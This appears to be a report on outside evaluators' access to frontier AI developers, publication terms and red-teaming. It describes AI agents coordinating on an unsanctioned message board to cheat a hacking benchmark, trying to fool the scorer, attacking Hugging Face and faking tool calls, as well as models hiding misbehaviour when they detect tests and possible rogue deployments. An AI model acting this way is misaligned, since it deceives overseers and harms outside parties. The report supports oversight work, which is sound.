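The highest level of access is talking freely to staff. An evaluator needs this to check whether the records are complete, because missing records may not be apparent from the ones it is given. It is also the best way to find out whether anyone who worked on a model thought it was unsafe to release. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees for a review of Anthropic's pilot risk report. Arranged interviews are useful, but the evaluator has to know whom to ask for. If staff can approach the evaluator, it may hear about problems it would never have thought to ask about.

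An evaluator doesn't have to gain these levels of access in order. It might interview ten engineers and never see a checkpoint. Each gap in access leaves some claims that the evaluator can't check, and a good report identifies them.

### Why testing the final checkpoint comes too late

Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four assessors, argues that testing the final checkpoint can't catch failures during training or internal deployment. Agents run code and use tools while they train, so they can do damage long before release. OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, according to an OpenAI presentation cited in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). A company may also use a model to work on its own code before anyone outside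 the company knows the model exists.

Evaluators who see only the final checkpoint may also be unable to tell how a problem arose. Suppose a model starts cheating halfway through training and the developer trains it to stop. The model may have stopped, or it may have learned to cheat only where nobody catches it, and the two could look the same in a test of the finished model. An evaluator with earlier checkpoints and the training records could see when the cheating began and what rewarded it, and would have a better chance of telling whether the fix worked.

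Apollo's work at OpenAI follows this reasoning. According to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions:

- Training gave the models no incentive to subvert.
- Strong tests and red-teaming don't bring out subversion.
- The models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

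An outsider with only the finished model could make some progress on the claim about strong tests, but very little on the others.

Apollo Research accepts that a developer understands its own training runs far better than an outsider does. But it argues that detecting scheming (a model secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) takes different skills from building models, and that a company doesn't need those skills to make a good product. An outside group can develop them once and use them at several developers. Apollo admits that this only works if outside assessment of training runs becomes normal, because most of the advantage of specialising disappears if only one developer ever lets it in.

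### When a model notices the test

All testing assumes that a model's behaviour in the test is evidence of how it will behave in use. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes how this assumption can fail. In one example, from Apollo, Claude 3.7 correctly recognised in its reasoning that it was facing a test and decided against misbehaving. An evaluator who saw only its behaviour would have recorded a pass.

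Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Hobbhahn (2025), the head of Apollo, reported in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that the rate was 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py" during the test. Covert harmful behaviour rose when researchers suppressed the awareness and fell when they increased it. This is fairly direct evidence that awareness makes models look safer than they are.

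A simple formula shows how large the error could be. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and misbehaves at rate p otherwise. If it recognises a share a of its tests, the evaluator will measure

**(1 − a) × p**

If a model's true rate of misbehavior is 5% and it recognizes 20.6% of tests, the evaluator measures about 4%, which is close. If it recognizes 90% of tests, the evaluator measures 0.5% and may call the model safe. The error could be larger than the formula implies, because the most tempting opportunities to misbehave may also look the most like tests.

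Apollo Research (2026) concludes that evaluators need deeper access, including to model internals. Raw chains of thought can reveal that a model suspects it is being tested, but the model could leave that suspicion out of its written reasoning. Records from real use show what the model did on ordinary work, when it had less reason to suspect a test, though it could treat all its work as a possible test.

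### METR's Frontier Risk Report

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR ran a pilot exercise at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might act against the companies' wishes. METR published the results in May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time, including their raw chains of thought.

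80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes METR's research, led by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, as the first systematic study of what new models could get away with inside the companies that built them. METR concluded that models at all four companies it studied had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments". A rogue deployment is a set of agents running without the company's knowledge or permission, for example to get more computing power for their own purposes. METR red-teamer David Rein also worked inside Anthropic, where he found several weaknesses that a model could exploit.

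The study found that models could start something small. It did not establish that they could keep it going once staff began looking for it, or that any of them had tried. No outsider could have reached this conclusion from released products, because it depends on which internal models exist and what the companies let them do. Studying four companies also made it harder to dismiss the problem as one firm's bad luck.

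Events soon supported METR's warning. Within two months of its publication, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a benchmark. METR had a somewhat different scenario in mind, but the agents did have the opportunity to organise without permission.

### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk and Cotra then investigated that incident with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and started work in its offices that evening, planning to spend two days there. In their first report, they questioned how OpenAI had constructed the datasets, and OpenAI then invited them back for two days in early August. In their second, they noted that the data was still incomplete, and OpenAI had them back for two more days in mid-August, with a fuller set of transcripts.

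By the end, Wijk and colleagues had about 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each showing one agent's actions and raw chain of thought. They couldn't query the internal model most involved in the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

Three investigators working for six days would each have had to read about 72 extremely long transcripts a day, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents, using around $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the agents they were investigating also ran on that model.

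OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to hack a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. The trouble started because some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat and noticed that other agents were using the same internal software store. On 8 July one of them began leaving messages there, and within a few hours more than 50 had joined in.

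The agents soon worked out how to generate the flag for any task. OpenAI didn't check transcripts to see how agents had obtained their flags, so submitting a generated flag would have worked. But the agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any flag they hadn't obtained in the intended way, so hundreds of them set about trying to fool that check.

The agents became quite organised. One agent sent out about a tenth of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably wreck their own task but might teach the group something. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, since the agents hoped to find clues there about how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that were on the board before the attack, and over 90% quickly joined in. Their chains of thought show that they recognised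 the attack as out of scope and unethical.

Without the raw chains of thought, the investigators would have had trouble telling whether the agents were interested in the scorer or trying to steal the answers. The difference affects how to prevent a repeat, because securing the answers better wouldn't have addressed the agents' interest in the scorer.

The investigation also showed that records can be wrong. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contained faked tool calls, where the transcript showed one command while the agent ran another. The fakes they found were small tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out larger ones, because a better fake would be harder to spot.

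Relying on AI agents for the analysis also introduced errors. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt wrote that the agents' outputs were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". One automated search for faked tool calls missed those made by the agent that had founded the message board. Until their third visit, the investigators also thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, was a stage of a project, when it was part of an agent's name.

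The investigators answered seven questions about what happened between 26 June and 13 July. The agreed scope did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should look for root causes, such as particular training runs that reinforced the behaviour, and could take weeks or months.

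Mother Jones rightly called the work "not exactly a complete study", and Wijk and colleagues don't claim that it is one. The broad account seems solid, because it rests on the agents' own messages and on transcripts that cover the vast majority of the activity. Figures that depend on AI agents sorting messages into categories deserve less trust. The investigators deserve credit because they kept complaining about gaps in the data, and OpenAI does because it filled many of them.

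### The agreements of autumn 2026

Reuters reported in October that Anthropic has three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question, and those in the middle tier get more information. METR's team of six is in the top tier and has access similar to an employee's. Publication rights also differ by tier. OpenAI has no tiers and negotiated separate terms with each of its assessors.

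The table compares the main terms. A dash marks a point that public accounts leave unclear.

| Agreement | Duration | Models | Records | Internal messages | Staff contacts | Who may refuse a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lowest tier (SecureBio) | — | — | Material for reviewing one chapter of the August risk report | — | — | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, middle tier | — | — | More than in the lowest tier | — | — | Anthropic |
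| Anthropic, top tier (METR, six people) | Ongoing since October | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams can use, without details of model architecture | Roughly what the risk teams see, except customer data and privileged legal material | No privileged legal exchanges; otherwise — | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Anthropic, for the excluded categories |
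| OpenAI and Apollo (six people) | Four months | Selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints | Relevant training data, test results, records of training interventions, flagged behaviour | No Slack | Pre-approved staff; others only after Apollo tells OpenAI | OpenAI, on grounds of feasibility, security or intellectual property |
| OpenAI and METR | — | Relevant checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Transcripts and monitoring records from that run | No Slack | — | OpenAI, which must agree to the access |
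| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks from early December | A handful, including at least one internal-only model, with raw chains of thought | Selected alignment tests, many transcripts, safety case documents | No Slack | Pre-approved researchers | OpenAI, though Transluce can appeal to executives and a board committee |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | — | Internal models during training | "Deep access" to internal systems | No Slack | Works with OpenAI's researchers | — |

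METR has much freer access at Anthropic than any of the four assessors has at OpenAI, and the gap is largest in contact with staff. Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to treat METR's team like colleagues who work on alignment risk. At OpenAI, if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. This may deter employees from sharing awkward information.

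METR's access at Anthropic also has a gap that could matter. Anthropic withholds model architecture, the basic design of the model, because it fears leaks by evaluators who may also work for other companies. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, chains of thought would be weaker evidence, and an evaluator who didn't know about the design might trust them too much. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it, but METR would still need to know enough to ask for them.

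Transluce has the clearest terms for handling a refusal. Its report will list the requests that OpenAI declined and explain how the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers will be able to see where the evidence is limited, though this can't force OpenAI to hand anything over.

### Do OpenAI's pilots meet Altman's pledge?

Critics say that OpenAI's terms fall well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September. "The assessors have very narrow scopes to their access," said Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She added that only two of the four assessors seemed to have real permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack messages. Staff often discuss a problem in messages before writing it up, and they may never write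 it up.

OpenAI replied that no standards currently exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to talk to staff who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, the ones that matter most for assessing important safety claims.

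Ahmad has a point about depth. According to ITPro, the resources include checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, which are high up the ladder. But the access is still not like an employee's. OpenAI promised only "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", and Transluce says plainly that the two are not comparable. The lack of standards is a fair reason to start with a pilot, and OpenAI could have described the pilot as a first step towards Altman's pledge. Transluce expects a follow-up with broader and deeper access in early 2027, though the two sides haven't settled the details.

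### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels for comparing arrangements like these. The levels describe how much confidence an audit can justify, taking account of how long it lasts, how much non-public information the auditor sees and how far the auditor has to take the company's word.

At level 1, an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time and with limited access. This is roughly the best that outside evaluators could usually get when the paper came out. A level 2 audit goes deeper and covers the organisation as well as its models, and the paper treats it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At level 3, the auditor must also be able to rule out serious deception by the company. Level 4 means continuous checking strong enough to support a treaty between countries that don't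 trust each other. Nobody has fully developed the methods needed for levels 3 and 4 yet.

None of the autumn agreements is a full audit, because no evaluator is assessing whether a developer meets a complete outside standard. Judged by access alone, SecureBio's review at Anthropic and OpenAI's pilots with Transluce and Apollo fit best at level 1, because they are narrow and the two pilots have end dates. Apollo's pilot has some features of level 2, because it covers training records and internal use as well as the models. METR's alignment assessment at OpenAI examines one training run in depth but not the company as a whole, so it also belongs at level 1. Goodfire's work is hard to place because it is mainly for OpenAI's own staff.

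METR's team at Anthropic comes closest to level 2. Its access is ongoing and covers practices and incidents as well as models. It falls well short of level 3 because Anthropic controls all the systems METR relies on for information. If a few managers wanted to hide a training run, METR would probably learn of it only from an employee.

### Can six people cover a large company?

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with documents and to miss things as a result. He also used Anthropic's comparison with bank supervisors to criticize the arrangement, since large banks have whole teams of resident examiners with decades of established practice.

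How much this matters depends on the kind of problem. Suppose evaluators read a random fraction f of a company's records, and a problem appears in k of them. The chance of reading at least one of those records is approximately

**1 − (1 − f)ᵏ**

If the team reads 2% of the records, it has a 2% chance of seeing a problem that appears once, about an 18% chance of seeing one that appears ten times, and about an 87% chance of seeing one that appears a hundred times. A small team can therefore find widespread problems but will probably miss rare ones. This is a serious limitation with AI because a single incident could do great harm.

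The formula assumes that the evaluators choose the sample and recognise the problem when they see it. If the developer picks which records to show them, even a common problem can stay hidden. Freedom to search therefore helps a small team more than extra staff would help a team that sees only selected files. Talking to employees also helps, because one good tip can lead evaluators to a record that random reading would almost certainly miss.

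AI agents can help a small team do more, and METR could hardly have investigated the Hugging Face incident without them. But the agents often made mistakes, so people still have to check whatever matters most. Krell is right that six people can't vouch for everything Anthropic does. They can answer a few well-chosen questions, as long as nobody takes their silence on the rest as reassurance. He suggests judging Anthropic by whether it expands the team as its models become more capable, which seems fair.

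### Does deeper access create security risks?

Anyone with access to a developer's secrets could leak them or become a target for hackers or foreign governments. Evaluators who work with several developers could also pass one company's methods to another without meaning to. A leak of training methods would cost a company money, while a leak of the model could put a dangerous system in the hands of people who would remove its safeguards.

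A company can manage much of this risk by controlling how evaluators see sensitive material. OpenAI did this in a separate pilot, described in The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August 2026. The two could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they were accompanied on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. Deep access and tight security can therefore go together, at least for two people over three weeks.

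Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them in advance could train its model to pass them, deliberately or by accident. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) treats privacy as a problem for both sides, since the developer has to protect its model and the evaluator has to protect its tests. Working on the developer's own devices protects the model but makes the tests harder to protect, because the developer may be able to see what the evaluator runs.

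Security is a good reason to keep model weights on site, screen evaluators and limit their work for competitors, but a weaker reason to restrict which employees they may talk to. The company already trusts those employees with its secrets, and the evaluators have signed confidentiality agreements. A list of approved contacts does little to stop a determined leaker who can already read source code, but it makes it harder for evaluators to hear from employees the company would rather keep quiet.

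## What evaluators are allowed to publish

Evaluators with good access learn things they can't publish. Developers show them confidential material and usually keep some control over the public report in return. The kind of control matters to readers because it determines whether a developer can remove only a few sensitive details or a whole finding.

### How developers limit a report

The strictest limit is prior approval, which stops an evaluator from publishing any non-public fact until the developer agrees, so the developer can keep a fact secret by not answering. METR worked under this limit in early 2026 on its Frontier Risk Report. It wrote a private report for each of the four companies, the companies approved the non-public information it could disclose, and it then wrote the public version. The contract that Reuters viewed also required the company's consent.

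With redaction, the evaluator writes the report it wants to publish and the developer has to choose what to remove. A contract can list the categories that the developer may remove, such as customer data or unfixed security holes. If the developer then tries to remove an embarrassing test result, the evaluator can object that it doesn't fit any of those categories.

METR (2025) made a similar check when it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR compared Anthropic's redactions to the report with the reasons Anthropic had given in public, and found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. Not every review includes this check. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, published in May 2026, criticised Anthropic's argument but did not judge whether the company was right to leave out non-public evidence.

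Other contracts let the developer ask for almost any redaction. OpenAI will receive Transluce's report before its release and can request the removal of "intellectual property and other non-public information". "Non-public information" covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns. Despite the word "request", Transluce describes the clause as an important restriction on its editorial control and warns that it may be unable to share its full evidence.

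A broad right to redact doesn't always do much damage. METR's evaluation of GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in 2025, also went through company review. According to Lucas Sato of METR, the review removed details and exact wording from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said the removals didn't affect METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought the review was reasonable for a report that METR had not intended as "a robust formal oversight artifact". That defence applies less easily to embedded evaluators, because they are supposed to provide oversight.

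Some contracts bar an evaluator from publishing any results about models that the developer uses only internally. Transluce has accepted this restriction from OpenAI, so it can publish results only about OpenAI's released models. The restriction removes much of the public benefit of giving evaluators early access. A developer has good reason to keep an unreleased product secret for a while, but that justifies a delay better than a ban. Transluce did not say in its announcement whether it could publish the results once OpenAI released the model.

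Under an attestation requirement, such as Apollo's at OpenAI, an evaluator can publish what employees say as fact only after the company formally confirms it. This is reasonable because employees can be mistaken. An engineer who mentions over lunch that a monitoring tool was off for a weekend may have the wrong weekend or the wrong tool. A written confirmation also puts the company on record. However, the company can keep a true claim out of the report by declining to confirm it, so the evaluator should treat the engineer's remark as a lead and ask for the tool's logs.

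A developer may also want time to fix a weakness before attackers hear about it. METR and Redwood Research finished their three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring system on 11 August 2026, and METR published the results on 22 October. Some of those ten weeks must have gone into writing, so they don't show how long OpenAI held the report back. Delays matter more when the company is already using the model in the report, since the public may learn of a danger only after a newer model has replaced that one. A fixed deadline would give the company time to make repairs but prevent it from postponing publication forever.

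If an evaluator and a developer disagree about a redaction, the contract may let the evaluator appeal to someone more senior. Transluce must first raise disagreements with its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also get an unredacted version of Transluce's findings.

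This helps protect against a manager who wants to hide bad news, because the committee will see it anyway. But the committee belongs to the organisation that controls OpenAI, and Transluce doesn't describe any right to publish if the committee sides with the company.

### The right to say that something is missing

The main check on these limits is the evaluator's right to tell readers about them. Transluce can list the access requests that OpenAI declined and say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions on publication meaningfully affected its conclusions. Similarly, in its largest project at Anthropic, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

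An evaluator's right to say that a developer has removed something important from a report also makes unredacted reports more believable. Readers can take an evaluator's silence as a sign that nothing important is missing, but only if the evaluator's contract allows it to disclose such removals and it always does.

It can be hard to describe a redaction without revealing what was removed. If an evaluator says only that redactions affected the conclusions, readers can't tell in which direction. They would learn more if the evaluator could add whether the missing evidence made it more or less worried.

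AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, gives evaluators a shared way to report such conditions. It sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations and includes a checklist that lets readers compare the terms of different assessments.

The standard can't make developers accept good terms, because the Forum has no power over them. A checklist also needs some explanation, because a box recording only that the developer could redact the report would look the same for METR's GPT-5 evaluation, where the redactions hardly mattered, and for its work at Anthropic in autumn 2026, where they mattered a great deal.

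### METR's report on acceleration at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published a report on how much AI is speeding up AI research and development at Anthropic, and whether anything was likely to stop it from speeding up further. If AI models greatly accelerate the development of their successors, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems without human help.

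METR worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces its summary of the evidence, which included:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models
- records of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models and how much computing power it used
- staff numbers, and which staff had contributed to which advances
- surveys in which employees estimated how much AI helped them
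- about 15 interviews with key staff.

Two Anthropic researchers also met METR frequently and spent a lot of time collecting and analysing data. METR believed the two researchers knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring this kind of acceleration. But the agreed scope of the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld some relevant information it considered too sensitive to share even with METR.

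METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. METR compared how fast the index scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was about 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR was a little more cautious overall. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported that METR's team had some disagreements about the evidence.

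The cause of the acceleration was harder to establish than its speed. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) didn't explain it. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but stressed that this estimate was very uncertain. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly used AI as an assistant and that it seldom worked entirely on its own.

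Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal Slack polls, those using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Employees had put little effort into them, and a company doesn't speed up 12-fold just because each employee finishes certain tasks that much faster.

METR also saw no evidence of a bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it got more detailed information.

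The benchmark figure could also overstate how much more useful the models have become, because the index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. METR thought it could also have erred in the other direction, for example by giving too little weight to signs that some growth rates had risen again very recently.

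Anthropic let METR publish results about unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR identified them by codenames such as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that Anthropic had finished training these three between July and October. METR said its estimate of the acceleration was higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic had earlier reported in its documentation for a model called Haiku 5.5 because METR's estimate included newer, unreleased models. Under the restriction Transluce accepted at OpenAI, METR couldn't have published the higher figure.

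### What Anthropic removed, and why

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the public version, and METR said the company had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes the detailed description of the data METR had seen and, according to Mowshowitz, the analysis of bottlenecks.

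METR could still freely publish its general conclusions about risk, and it tried to show readers where information was missing. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces part of the report in German, including METR's explanation of the redactions. METR provided a table of important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, and said that the table and explanations elsewhere in the report covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the confidential information.

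METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit it together. The public can't easily weigh that evidence or compare it with evidence from elsewhere, so METR concluded that people have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for a question this important.

Anthropic's redactions make some of METR's conclusions harder to assess than others. Readers can see the benchmark estimate and its range of error, and can partly check it against models that Anthropic has released. They have much less basis for judging the conclusion about bottlenecks, because Anthropic removed the supporting analysis. METR was openly unsure of that conclusion, which is also the most informative about what will happen next.

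Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the case for acceleration is stronger than it was allowed to make. He may be right, but the unpublished evidence could be informative without all pointing the same way. METR said it had several plausible interpretations, which is a reason not to assume the most alarming one.

Anthropic replied on the day of publication. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In the post, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he acknowledged that "We redacted a lot" and that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He thought Anthropic had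 made the right decision, and said the company was still considering the pros and cons.

McCandlish also said that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling increasingly dangerous models. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought, after reading the report and the policy, that Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". If she is right, some of the evidence that Anthropic removed may bear on whether it is following its own rules, and a company's judgement about what to redact deserves the least trust on that kind of question.

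### One finding under five agreements

The terms can differ greatly, as an invented example shows. An employee tells an evaluator that an unreleased model wrote that a piece of software had passed every test, when a third of the tests had failed.

At OpenAI, Transluce couldn't publish this finding because it concerns an internal-only model. Transluce could ask for the transcripts and, if OpenAI refused, report the refusal and its effect on the assessment. It could also tell the Safety and Security Committee everything. Its best chance of telling the public something specific would be to test whether a released model misreports results in the same way.

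**Apollo** couldn't publish the employee's remark as fact until OpenAI confirmed it. It would also have to involve OpenAI before questioning an employee who wasn't an approved contact. Apollo can see test results and records of flagged behaviour, so it might be able to find the false report without relying on the employee. The contract's terms for redaction and unreleased models would determine whether Apollo could publish what it found.

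At OpenAI, METR would be well placed to investigate if the model came from the training run it is studying, because it can see transcripts from that run. Under the terms of its Frontier Risk Report, METR would have put the incident in a private report and needed OpenAI's approval to publish it. The autumn agreement is new, and METR's freedom to publish would depend on whether OpenAI kept the approval requirement.

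**METR at Anthropic** could probably tell the public the most. Under the terms of the November report, METR could publish a general conclusion about the risk, although Anthropic could redact the incident itself. METR could then say that its conclusion depended on redacted evidence. McCandlish described that project as separate from the embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic has promised more freedom to publish. If those evaluators can really release their key findings "without editorial control", METR's embedded team could report the misreporting itself, perhaps with the model's codename but without the technical details.

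The incident would fall outside SecureBio's review unless the misreported tests dealt with chemical or biological weapons. SecureBio also can't assume it has the same publication rights as METR, because those rights differ by tier.

In the table, "uncertain" marks an answer that turns on the exact wording of the contract.

| Evaluator | Could it publish the incident? | Could it say that something was missing? |
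|---|---|---|
| Transluce at OpenAI | No | Yes, including which requests OpenAI refused |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Not on the employee's word alone; otherwise uncertain | Uncertain |
| METR at OpenAI | Uncertain; under its early 2026 terms, only with approval | Uncertain |
| METR at Anthropic | Under the November terms, only if Anthropic chose not to redact it; the embedded team may have more freedom | Yes, under the November terms |
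| SecureBio at Anthropic | Uncertain, and probably outside its scope | Uncertain |

### When is redaction justified?

Customer data is the easiest case. Someone who asked a chatbot about an illness didn't agree to appear in a safety report, and readers rarely need their personal details to understand what the model did. Evaluators can usually describe the behaviour or report totals instead.

The risk of misuse is also a strong reason to withhold details, at least for a time. If an evaluator finds a way to switch off a company's monitoring, publishing the exact steps before the company has fixed the weakness would help attackers far more than ordinary readers. The evaluator can still say that the weakness exists, how serious it is and whether the company has fixed it.

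Trade secrets are a harder case. McCandlish's argument is better than a simple appeal to profit, because a rival that copied Anthropic's methods might speed up too, which would add to the danger METR was investigating. But his argument applies mainly to evidence of how Anthropic got faster, and is weaker for evidence that shows only that it got faster or that AI was responsible. Some evidence reveals both, so an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic removed too much.

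The objection to redaction is that a conclusion without evidence has to be taken on trust. Trust can still be worth something. Suppose a reader wants to know whether Anthropic faces a serious bottleneck, and METR reports that it found none. The reader can update with the standard rule for evidence:

**new odds = old odds × (a ÷ b)**

Here a is the chance that METR would report this if there were no bottleneck, and b is the chance that it would report this if there were one.

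Imagine two readers who both start with a 20% belief that there is no serious bottleneck, which is odds of 1 to 4. They agree that a is 80%. The first trusts METR to spot most bottlenecks and sets b at 10%, so the report multiplies the odds by eight and belief rises to about 67%. The second thinks METR could easily miss one and sets b at 40%. The odds only double, and belief rises to about 33%. (All these numbers are invented.)

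If METR could publish its analysis, two readers who disagree about its report could check the analysis for mistakes and might then disagree less. With the analysis redacted, they can argue only about how good METR is, so readers who already trust METR will tend to believe the report and the rest will have little reason to change their minds.

There are some reasons to trust METR here. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, so it wasn't simply confirming what it already believed. METR was also open about its doubts. McCandlish's agreement adds a little support because he has seen the evidence, but Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its research is speeding up.

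Letting somebody else read the full 100 pages would be better. A second evaluator could read them under the same confidentiality rules and say publicly whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the report, by subpoena if necessary. Either option would protect Anthropic's methods from rivals much better than publication would. The EU's Code of Practice already similarly distinguishes between what officials receive and what the public sees.

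Redactions could also expire. A training method that gives Anthropic an advantage today may be common knowledge in a year, leaving little reason to hide it. Anthropic could agree with METR on a date for reviewing each redaction and restore whatever no longer needs protection. The public would still have to trust METR's conclusions at first, but outsiders could eventually check whether that trust was justified.

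## Red-teamers, from hired testers to uninvited researchers

Some red-teamers work under contracts much like those of embedded evaluators, with similar limits on what they can publish. Others have no agreement with the developer beyond the terms of an ordinary account. They can say more in public, but they risk a ban or a lawsuit.

Much of red-teamers' work concerns jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to do things its safeguards should prevent. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report that researchers still find universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide variety of harmful requests, in even the most advanced models. Both test models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers before release. They know the disclosure system well, but they would benefit from the better terms they propose.

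The table gives the usual terms for four groups of red-teamers.

| | How they get in | What the developer gives them | What they agree to | Where the finding goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired experts | Invitation or application | Often an unreleased model, sometimes without safeguards | A confidentiality agreement, with the developer approving publications | The developer, which publishes a summary |
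| Government institutes | Agreement with the developer | Depends on the agreement | The agreement, whose detailed terms are largely private | The developer, and sometimes a public report |
| Bounty participants | Open entry or application, depending on the programme | A list of the flaws that earn rewards | Programme rules, often with a confidentiality agreement | The developer, often through a bounty platform |
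| Uninvited researchers | An ordinary account | Nothing extra | The terms of service | Any channel they can find, or the public |

### Experts hired before a release

Before launching GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages. They had several months with versions of the model from different stages of training, according to OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. In *Early access for safety testing*, OpenAI later invited safety researchers to apply for access to its next models.

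OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the fullest public account of the terms. OpenAI uses "red teaming" only for attempts to break particular safeguards. It also hires specialists to try realistic tasks and fill in surveys about the results. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks online, biology experts worked through their own scenarios with a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, however harmful. They then judged how much its guidance would help a novice.

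Testers need models both with and without safeguards. If a model with safeguards refuses to help with a weapon, the tester learns little about what the model could provide without them. Testing a "helpful-only" model, which lacks those safeguards, can reveal that it gives dangerous advice, but not whether an ordinary user could get it.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and some decline. It says payment never depends on the results. The post gives no standard rate or testing period.

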